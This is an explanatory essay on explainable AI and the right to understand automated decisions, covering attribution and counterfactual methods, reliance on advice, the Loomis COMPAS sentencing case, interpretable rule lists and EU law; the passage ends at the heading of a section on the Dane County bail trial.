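# Explainability and the right to understand automated decisions in courts, hiring and driving

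## What it means to understand an automated decision

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced a given output. The output may be an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court, a ranking of job applicants, or a car's lane change. The person who acts on the output is often not the person affected by the result.

Demand for explanations grew as the methods for building these systems changed. Statisticians once wrote scoring formulas by hand, using quantities that already had names. In machine learning, a program derives the rule from a large file of past cases. This rule, called the model, may combine thousands or millions of variables, many of them unnamed, while a person looking for the reason behind a decision can hold perhaps five to seven in mind. Miller (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence*, observes that engineers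 understand the algorithm that builds the model but often cannot understand why the model gave a particular answer.

Explainability has no agreed definition. Miller's working definition is that a decision is explainable if someone can understand the reason for it and knows how to change the inputs to get a different answer. Under this definition, explainability depends on who is trying to understand the decision, and people ask for explanations for quite different purposes.

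### Who needs to understand, and for what

The decision maker is the person who acts on the output, such as the judge, the hiring manager or the driver. This person must follow or overrule the advice in a single case, and Miller points out that overruling it sensibly takes some grasp of why it is wrong. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim of such users as appropriate trust, and gives the example of a doctor with a tool that scores patients' risk. The doctor wants an overview of the system while the tool is new and later, when treating a patient, wants the reasons for that patient's score.

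The affected person is the one the decision is about, such as the defendant or the job applicant. She typically sees one decision and has no training in statistics. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things an explanation could do for her: help her understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. The last two rest on different assumptions about the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that advice on what to change, which the field calls recourse, takes the decision as correct, whereas a person who contests it suspects it is mistaken.

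*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a human makes the final decision, the affected person must also understand how that human used the machine's recommendation. A defendant could learn everything about a risk score and still not know how the judge interpreted it.

The outside auditor checks the system or its results, usually after the fact. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) groups regulators, auditors and judges in this role, though a judge can also be a decision maker. She is one when she consults a score to set bail, and an auditor when she reviews whether someone else's use of a score was lawful. Auditors want formal, complete explanations, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this can conflict with the simplicity that ordinary users want.

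According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, researchers designed explainable AI mainly to help data scientists understand and improve their own models. A tool that helps an engineer find bugs may be of little use to a rejected applicant. The interests of decision makers and the people they decide about can also conflict. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) observes that decision makers do not always have an incentive to speak up for those people, and that they need explanations partly to understand their own legal liability.

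### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

The simplest way to understand an output is to read the model. An interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules or a points table, is simple enough that a person can read or recompute how it reaches its output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a three-rule model that predicts new arrests from only age and the number of past crimes. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score for US courts that uses more than 130 inputs. More inputs also create more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-entry forms will contain an error, and few defendants will be able to find it.

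A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method or text gives afterwards, while the model itself stays closed or too complicated to follow. Rudin objects to these explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a person reading it cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10%. Worse, an explanation can match every output and still misreport the cause. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, which both correlate with race in the data. A second model built to imitate it could predict its outputs quite well from race, and would then attribute a defendant's score to race even though the first model did not use it.

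Miller and Rudin disagree about whether a court or a company would lose accuracy by using only interpretable models. Miller says that extra complexity seems to improve accuracy in many tasks. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, though her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns, where she finds little difference between simple and complex methods once the data is well prepared. Court records and application forms fit that description. For images, such as those from a car's camera, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

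The label "interpretable" needs checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, treat it as a claim that the maker has to prove. Their example is attention, a component of language models. Researchers thought its weights showed what a model relied on, until later work cast doubt on this. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, counts logistic regression, a standard formula in credit scoring, as interpretable for anyone well versed in machine learning, but most loan applicants don't have that knowledge.

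Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, and a local explanation covers one output. The two can differ and both be true. In Górski's example, a credit model gives income half the weight across all applicants, but credit history decides the outcome in one case. An auditor looking for discrimination mostly needs the global explanation. The affected person wants to know about her own case, and average weights may mislead her about it.

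An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful, because their answers measure plausibility.

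Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation accurately describes how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation was made up.

Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for complex models, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating it as a matter of degree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical test, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The test is useful for chatbots, which can write fluent, persuasive explanations of their answers that don't reflect the computation behind them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with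 Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring the faithfulness of these explanations as an open problem, because tests rely on different assumptions and give different results.

### How attribution and counterfactual methods work

Most post-hoc explanations of scores and rankings are either feature attributions or counterfactuals. A feature attribution estimates how much each input (a "feature") raised or lowered the output.

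*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a document, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a weighted sum with a limited number of terms to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and shows the weights to the user. The sum only has to match the model for inputs similar to the original.

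Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The program classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. People with no training in computing can see that these words have nothing to do with religion and that the program will fail on posts from elsewhere.

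SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how SHAP starts from the average output, the best guess someone could make without knowing anything about the case. It then reveals the inputs one by one and records how far each moves the expected output. The order can matter. Suppose a rule gives 4 points only to people who have both a certificate and five years' experience, and we compare someone who has both with someone who has neither. Whichever input is revealed first adds nothing, and the second gets all 4 points. SHAP averages over every possible order, so each input gets 2 points.

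Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing a model's output among its inputs meets three conditions. The shares add up to the difference between the model's average output and its actual output. A missing input gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share never falls. The proof does not determine which average to use.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan that she would have got if she had earned £45,000. A program finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that flips the result. Several changes would usually flip it, and the smallest is not always the most useful to know about. The lender can keep the model secret, which is partly why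 the method appeals to companies.

### One applicant, explained twice

Suppose a company scores job applicants with a formula that gives 1 point for each year of experience, 4 points for a certificate, and 2 points for each band reached on a test. Anyone with 10 points or more gets an interview. One applicant has 3 years of experience, has no certificate, and reached band 2 on the test. She scores 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 and hears nothing more.

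The average applicant has 5 years, half of all applicants hold the certificate (an average of 0.5), and the average test band is 2. The average score is therefore 5 + 2 + 4 = 11. For a formula that just adds up weighted inputs, if the inputs vary independently, each input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

| Input | Points per unit | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
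|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Certificate | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Test band | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The attributions add up to −4, the drop from 11 to 7. By this account, short experience and the missing certificate contributed equally to the drop, and the test contributed nothing.

The counterfactual explanation is that with a certificate she would have scored 11 and got the interview. This is just as correct, but it leaves a different impression because the certificate now looks decisive. Three more years of work would also have got her the interview, with exactly the 10 points she needed, and so would two more test bands, with 11. The test had an attribution of zero only because she did as well as the average applicant, and it still supplied 4 of her 7 points.

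An attribution depends as much on the choice of comparison group as on the formula. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, found the same choice in US credit law, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants their main reasons. The official commentary lets a lender compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who barely passed. If nine in ten of the people who barely pass at this company hold the certificate, comparing her with them changes the certificate's attribution from −2 to −3.6 and makes it the main reason for the rejection, even though her score is still 7.

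Counterfactual explanations also have hidden assumptions, as Barocas and colleagues show. They list the features that would have to change, and the applicant has to work out how to change them. An applicant who is told she needs three more years of experience can only wait, and the advice holds only if the company still uses the same formula in three years. People can also rarely change one feature without changing others. A borrower who moves to a better-paid job raises her income but loses her length of service, which the lender may also count.

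The applicant can't learn from either explanation whether the certificate matters for the job. The numbers would be the same if the company gave those 4 points for a swimming badge. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this. A counterfactual describes what the system's "belief" depends on, and their example is a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. Whether the certificate deserves its points is a question of justification, meaning the reasons a decision is right under the rules that govern it. Górski argues that affected people need this justification more than the arithmetic.

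### What the affected person and the auditor can conclude

The example makes the tools look more useful than they are, because anyone can read the formula. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical way to assess how much the applicant would learn from "−2, −2, 0" if the company kept the formula secret. It starts with all the models that could have given her a 7, then keeps only those that would also have produced this explanation. If the remaining models can still score other applicants in every way that was possible before, she has learned nothing from the explanation about the model's behaviour beyond her own score.

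They prove that this happens often. SHAP values reveal nothing in this sense about a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) if the tree may be of any size, and counterfactuals reveal nothing about a function known only to be smooth. Both become informative once the reader knows that the model is simple or stable, for example that the tree has few levels or that small changes in the inputs cannot change the score sharply. The proofs concern data in tables, which is what courts and employers mostly use to compute their scores. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence of the model's simplicity or stability along with the explanation, and should draw no wider conclusions from the explanation without that evidence.

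Freiesleben and colleagues use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about people who want to contest a decision. Suppose a borrower is refused a loan, and LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. That looks absurd, and she may well have found an error somewhere among cases like hers, but her own refusal could still be correct.

They name three kinds of evidence that bear on the case itself. First, the recorded inputs may be wrong. If the company has 3 years on file for an applicant who has worked for 6, her true score is 10 and the company's own rule gives her the interview. Second, other models with an equally good record may give a different result for her, which would mean that the arbitrary choice of model decided the outcome. Third, the model may have lacked facts that would reverse its answer. I think an explanation can still help her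 find such evidence, since an applicant who already holds the certificate mentioned in the counterfactual learns that the company's file is wrong.

### The expected route to a better decision

The hope behind XAI is that a decision maker who sees the reasons for each output can compare them with what she knows, overrule the advice when the reasons are bad, and follow it otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose program diagnoses flu, listing sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows about flu, so she can judge whether those are good grounds. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, likewise treat the user's intuition as her guide to when to override the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the hope is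 that a rationale will let people assess the logic of the advice instead of accepting whatever fits their prior intuitions.

Miller describes a hypothetical case in which explanations work well. A personnel team tests a program that screens CVs. The attributions show that it marks a woman down for gymnastics and for having led a society for women in technology. A counterfactual search then shows that her CV would have passed if it had listed chess instead of gymnastics and left out the society. The team drops the program. However, the team was judging the tool and had time to compare several applicants, which is easier than what a manager faces with a single ranking on the screen.

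Each of these steps can fail. If the explanation is unfaithful, the manager is judging reasons that did not affect the decision. If she knows little about the subject, a bad reason will look like a good one. And a decision explained by a bad reason can still be right, since the applicant without the certificate may be unsuitable for some other reason.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets her check the AI's answer, and that insight into the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant. Their main example is an AI that claims a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but following one takes seconds, so a person can catch a false path even if she is bad at mazes. A list of weighted inputs doesn't allow such a check. However well the list describes the model, nobody can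 verify today that a defendant will appear in court next month or that an applicant will be good at the job. This is a serious problem for courts and employers that use explained scores. It is a weaker objection to explaining decisions to affected people and auditors, who often want to know precisely what the model did.

Theory also gives reason to expect only modest benefits from explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) considers an ideal reasoner who has the inputs and the output and knows how both relate to the truth. It proves that an explanation computed from those inputs and that output cannot improve the reasoner's decisions, because the explanation adds no new information. If explanations help real people, they do so because people miss or misuse information they already have.

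Decision makers may also have information that the model lacks. A doctor, for example, can see the patient, and knowing the model's inputs helps her work out what she needs to add. Rudin points out that a judge who can see that a risk score ignores the seriousness of the current charge knows that she has to weigh it herself.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

Researchers test whether the chain holds by comparing what people do when the advice is correct with what they do when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

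A hypothetical AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person who works with it follows 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one, so she gets 56 cases right by following the AI and 12 by overruling it, for a total of 68. When each answer comes with an explanation, she follows 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

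| Out of 100 cases | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected: underreliance | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong advice followed: overreliance | 8 | 14 |
| Cases the person gets right | 68 | 74 |

Her total rises by 6, so a company could truthfully advertise that explanations improve decisions. Yet she now catches only 6 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 12. She has also become worse at telling good advice from bad. She used to follow right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the gap is now 15 points. The explanation has made her follow the AI more often, which raises her total because this AI is usually right.

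The same change in behaviour does harm when the AI is weaker. If the AI is right in only 60 of 100 cases, and the percentages stay the same, her right answers fall from 66 to 63. The change neither helps nor harms her when the AI is right two times in three.

Even with the explanation, she scores lower than the AI, which would have scored 80 alone. The two are paired to achieve human-AI synergy, which means doing better together than either does alone. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance. To beat the AI, she has to correct more errors than she introduces by overruling its right answers. With the explanation, she corrects 6 and introduces 12. Real experiments can show a milder form of this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate at which they overruled wrong advice stayed at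 about 40%.

Accuracy alone would not show any of this, and neither would agreement with the AI, which rises from 64 cases to 82 in the example. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and criticises both measures on these grounds. The paper adds that someone who "follows" right advice may already have had the same answer in mind, in which case the AI made no difference and the table would not show it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments have people answer by themselves first, then see the advice and choose whether to revise their answer. Researchers can then identify the cases where someone switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and those where someone kept a right answer despite bad advice.

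Questionnaires about trust are no substitute because, as Raees and Papangelis note, people can express great trust in a system that tends to agree with them, whether or not they use it well. Confidence should be measured separately. It is calibrated when it matches how often a person is right, so someone who says she is 90% sure should be right nine times in ten. If the person in the example feels 90% sure with the explanation and gets 74 cases right, the explanation has raised her accuracy but left her overconfident. An experiment will detect that overconfidence only if it asks how sure she is.

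## The secret risk score in State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis went to prison after a Wisconsin judge consulted a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. The score came from COMPAS, the commercial program that Rudin compared with a three-rule model. Neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how COMPAS had calculated it. Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court set the conditions under which the state's judges may use such a score.

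### What the judge had in front of him

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the judge could still consider them. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached.

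Northpointe, a company now called equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. Staff complete it using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on risk assessment tools, it has 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Loomis's results came as a chart with three bars, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Each bar runs from 1 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as high. Loomis scored high on all three.

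The background report warned that the scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision, and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

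### Loomis's objections and the court's answers

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check the score because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including his number of earlier arrests (12). The court said he could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score unreliable.

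That reply covers the inputs but not the formula. A defendant who has the answers but not the weights can spot a mistyped number, but he can't tell whether correcting it would change his score or object that some factor counts for too much. The court also did not say how many of the other COMPAS questions had affected the three bars.

Loomis's second argument was that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups. Wisconsin's corrections department had warned that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but not if the judge weighed it along with everything else. It pointed out that the department expects its staff to disagree with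 the tool in about 10% of cases.

The third argument was about gender. Because COMPAS's method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not decide who was right. It held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the sentencing judge relied on gender.

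The court upheld the sentence and accepted the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS. It ruled that in future cases judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

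Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

### Could the warnings help a judge?

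The court also required a written notice in every background report that includes a COMPAS assessment. Besides the limits on use, the notice must give the judge five warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
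- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings are the same for every defendant, whether his score is right or wrong, so they give a judge reason to trust all scores less but almost no reason to trust one score less than another. Suppose a judge follows 80% of correct scores and 60% of incorrect ones, and the warnings lead her to disregard one in five of the scores she would otherwise have followed. She now follows 64% of correct scores and 48% of incorrect ones, and the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 16. Her overreliance has fallen, but her underreliance has risen.

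Only the warning about minority offenders distinguishes between defendants. It refers to work such as a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. According to the summary in *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be wrongly rated higher-risk. White defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black defendants who did to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Even a judge who accepts it doesn't learn from the warning how large the error is. She can hardly correct for it by treating the same score differently for Black and white defendants, because defendants have a due process right not to have race considered in their sentencing.

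A judge would find it more useful to know what goes into the score. The judge in this case said that COMPAS had reinforced what he already thought from Loomis's record and the nature of the offences. Whether the score could add support for his view depends on the formula. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the scores rest largely on criminal history. If so, the judge was mostly counting the same record twice. But Rudin cites evidence that COMPAS does not depend heavily on criminal history, in which case the score may have added something. The judge could not have known which account was right, and the five warnings would not have helped him find out.

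Abrahamson wanted judges to go further and discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least show an appeal court what the judge had understood. But the majority said it was in no position to evaluate the research on COMPAS, and a trial judge with a full calendar is unlikely to do better. It is also uncertain how much judges heed the scores. *Man and Machine*, a review of the research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

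### Secret but not complicated

Rudin writes that people may be unable to understand a model because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. If a complicated model is public, researchers know which inputs it uses and can experiment with it, whereas they may not even be able to run a secret one. An owner who wants to keep a model secret also has a reason to complicate it, because competitors could easily work out a very simple formula from its results.

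COMPAS appears to be secret but not complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, without standard machine learning, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it also suggest something close to a weighted sum. So Loomis did not need explanation tools such as LIME or SHAP. Only the company could have run the model to use them, and publishing the formula would have been simpler.

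COMPAS also doesn't seem to need its many questions. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a simple formula with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS did with 137. The two inputs were age and number of prior convictions, according to *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dartmouth's announcement of the study. By then, courts and corrections agencies had used COMPAS on more than a million offenders.

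Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, and asked them to predict which defendants would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

This second finding depended on the set-up. Dressel and Farid gave participants only five facts about each defendant, all of them relevant, and told them after every answer whether they were right. Judges get long files full of irrelevant detail and may never learn how a case turned out. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with and without that feedback, and also had people predict arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to the same five facts.

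| Share of correct predictions | Any new arrest | New arrest for violence |
|---|---|---|
| People, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People, without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression on five facts | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no arrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

People without feedback did very badly on violent crime because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. The 89% for COMPAS is less impressive than it looks because, as the last row shows, predicting that nobody would be arrested would match it.

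Lin and colleagues also used records from another risk tool, the LSI-R, in a state where 9% of offenders went back to prison. Some participants got fifteen facts about each person. The half of the offenders they rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R included 74%, and the half rated riskiest by a logistic regression included 80%. These results still support using some formula, and a court that wants one may do better with more than two inputs. But in these comparisons, the commercial tool was never more accurate than an ordinary formula that anyone could publish.

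### A model short enough to print

The model that Rudin sets against COMPAS is a rule list, which the user reads from the top, stopping at the first rule that fits:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
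4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list in the Broward County data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe how it works. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is a penalty for length. At λ = 0.005, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least half a percent of the cases, or about 31 of the 6,217 that it learned from. CORELS can also prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total.

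Angelino and colleagues tested such lists on defendants whose records had not been used to build them. The lists, which differed slightly in their age bands, were correct 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was correct 66.0% of the time. Predicting no new charge for anyone would have been correct about 54% of the time. The lists were about as accurate as COMPAS, but being able to read them did not reduce the errors, and both methods were wrong for about one defendant in three.

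An invented defendant, a man of 22 with two prior offences, is charged with shoplifting. The first rule doesn't fit him and the second does, so the rules predict an arrest. He can see that he would have got the opposite prediction if he had one fewer prior offence or were 24. If one of the two offences belongs to someone else with the same name, he knows the mistake is worth contesting. His lawyer can ask why turning 24 should make so much difference. The judge can see that the prediction would be the same if the charge were armed robbery.

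Loomis would probably have fared no better under this list, because his 12 earlier arrests suggest that he met the third rule. But his judge would have seen that the prediction merely restated a record he had already read, and could not reinforce it. The list also openly treats men and women differently, as Loomis suspected COMPAS of doing. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a woman of the same age and record. Lawyers could argue about whether that is acceptable without first guessing whether it happens.

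Angelino and colleagues do not recommend these particular lists for use in court. The program gives equal weight to wrongly predicting an arrest and wrongly predicting none, but a judge may consider one error worse than the other.

### Whether courts should use only interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models, and that good ones usually exist. Many different models tend to fit a limited set of records about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Her team entered such a model in a 2018 credit-scoring contest, although the organisers had asked for a black box with an explanation attached. It predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did, and it won a prize.

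She blames the business model for courts still buying secret scores. Companies would struggle to charge for a four-line rule list, and they lose nothing when a clerical error in a complicated score lengthens someone's sentence. She therefore suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Defenders of secrecy reply that people would game a published formula, but that worry has little force for a score based on age and past offences, which a defendant cannot change.

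The objection about accuracy is more serious, though it applies less to the scores that courts use now. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that machine learning gains most from text, audio and video, where the patterns are intricate. Criminal risk scores mostly use a handful of recorded facts, such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. Studies that compare complex with simple methods on such data have mixed results. But a future tool might analyze police reports or interview transcripts, and a short list of rules could well predict less accurately than that tool.

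Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters for images and speech, but her group has built readable steps into a complex image model. The model identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. The user sees the comparisons that produced the result. The model is about as accurate as the black-box models it was built from, but it is harder to train, and nobody has shown that the approach would work for court documents.

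Her proposed ban allows for this, since it applies only where the interpretable model is equally accurate. It doesn't settle what a court should do if the black box makes one or two more correct predictions per hundred defendants. The court would have to weigh that gain against the errors that defendants and lawyers could have caught in a model they could read, and the usual accuracy tests don't count those.

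### The judge's own reasons

Judges are responsible for explaining how they interpreted a score, and European human rights law requires them to give reasons for their decisions. The European Court of Human Rights derives this duty from the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, although the article does not mention the duty. Giving reasons shows the parties that the judge heard their arguments, helps them decide whether to appeal, and makes it harder for judges to decide arbitrarily.

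European judges have a fairly light duty to give reasons. They must answer the arguments that could change the outcome, but not every argument, and how much they must write depends on the case. The standard does not test whether their reasons are correct. If a defendant in Loomis's position argued that a decisive score was wrong, a European judge would presumably have to respond, but the duty does not clearly oblige her to disclose that she used an AI system or to explain how it works.

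The duty to give reasons also concerns justification more than cause. Legal scholars disagree about whether judges must disclose what led them to a decision or only give reasons that support it. The difference mattered in this case because the judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. That was a claim about cause, made after the fact by the person whose decision was being challenged. It may well have been true, but neither Loomis nor the appeal court could test it.

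One proposal in European legal scholarship would extend the duty by requiring judges to say which version of the system they used, at what stage of the case, how they checked its output, and whether it changed their first view. They would also have to explain how the system works in general and, where necessary, how it reached its result in the case at hand. The judge in Loomis could have described how he used the system, but he could not have explained how it worked or reached its result, because Northpointe had not told him.

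Critics doubt that judges could explain a complex model even with training, and the methods that might help give only approximations. Long technical passages could obscure the reasons that matter to the parties. The extra work would take up the time the system was supposed to save. In Brazil and Mexico, which already demand fuller reasoning, litigants often appeal simply because they disagree with the reasons. Judges would also have to defend a product in place of the company that sells it. Some scholars would rather have courts keep records of how they chose, tested and used a system, so that a reviewer could reconstruct what happened.

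The objections to technical explanations are strongest for complicated or secret systems. A judge who used the rule list could quote the whole model in her judgment and explain in a sentence how it applied to the defendant. Whatever the system, it is reasonable to ask her how she used the score, although her answer about whether it changed her mind is hard to verify.

### Courts in 2025 and 2026

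Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report in their 2026 review that most risk tools still rely on classical statistics. They could identify only one advanced machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools (including COMPAS) that measured how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to one who does not. The results ranged from 64% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

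Some judges have started to use chatbots to summarise documents and draft judgments. The models behind these chatbots are too complicated for anyone to read, and the companies that make them often keep them secret. In its guidelines, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, asks judges to disclose when they use chatbots and to mark the passages that a chatbot wrote.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties take effect in stages. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) explains that the Act treats AI for legal use as high-risk. The system's maker, which knows the formula, must supply instructions that explain what the system can and cannot do and help users interpret its output. Wisconsin instead leaves its warnings to whoever writes the background report. Article 86 of the Act also gives affected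 people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions must get an explanation a layperson can understand. That ruling interprets data protection law, which covers decisions made solely by automated means, so a defendant could not rely on it if the judge read a score and then genuinely decided for herself.

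## The published risk score in the Dane County bail trial

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, adopted a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates how an arrested person will behave if released before trial. Its formula is public and fits on a page, whereas the judge in Loomis, also a Wisconsin case, could not read the formula behind the score he used. From 2017 to 2019, the county and researchers at Harvard Law School ran a randomized trial in which the official who decided on bail saw the PSA in about half of the cases. The results show what the official did with a score he could look up and recompute.

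### Seven points and a score of 5

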